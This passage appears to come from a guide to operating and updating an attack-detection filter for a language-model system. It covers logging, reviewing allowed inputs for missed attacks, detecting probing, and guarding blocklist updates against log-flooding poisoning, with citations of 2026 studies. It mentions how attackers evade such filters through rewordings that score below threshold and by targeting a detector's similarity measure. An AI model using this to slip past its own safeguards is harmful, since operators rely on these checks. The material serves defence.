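For each check, the log should record the verdict, the highest score, the nearest entry, the threshold, and the versions of the encoder and the list. Without the version numbers, nobody can tell later whether scores changed because users changed their inputs or because the encoder or list was updated. The operator also needs to store the input itself, at least for a sample of checks, and delete it after a set time to protect users' privacy.

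Misses appear only among allowed inputs, so reviewing blocked inputs reveals only false positives. If one in 1,000 allowed inputs should have been blocked, a reviewer who reads 1,000 random ones will find about one miss. It is more efficient to review allowed inputs that scored just below the threshold, along with those that another filter flagged. A small random sample is still necessary, because a successful rewording may score far below the threshold.

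Probing can also show up in logs, often as a series of similar inputs with small changes. Some systems compare each query with earlier ones to find such series. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality and Robust Similarity* (2026) shows that an attacker can target the similarity measure used by one of these detectors, Blacklight. The detector therefore also needs to be tested against attackers who adapt to it.

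### Updating the entries

When a reviewer finds an attack that the filter missed, the operator should collect several variants of it before adding it to the blocklist, then use some to write the entry and others to test it. *Persona Guardrail* (2026) describes a stricter procedure for a filter in live use. The filter's developers keep all the variants from one attack campaign in the same group, so that near-copies can't appear in both the update material and the test. They accept a change only after testing it on separate attacks and real traffic.

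They also limit how many examples can come from any one source. Otherwise, someone could influence what the filter learns to block by flooding the logs with misleading inputs. On the boat website, a rival could submit hundreds of posts that mix boats with a competitor's name, hoping the next update would block the name.

*Persona Guardrail* labels new traffic with a stronger language model that is not given the filter's verdict. Reviewers then check the cases where the model and the filter disagree, and a sample of those where they agree. Checking only the disagreements would miss any cases that both got wrong.

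*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) likewise updated a live filter for six new threats. Each update started from at least 30 examples, which the developers kept out of the test set. Their score counted both missed threats and blocked harmless traffic.

Adding an entry to the blocklist never undoes an existing block, so the operator mainly has to check that the new entry doesn't block too many permitted inputs, and then let the attackers try again. Retraining a classifier can change how it classifies any input, so the operator also has to rerun all the earlier attacks on each new version.
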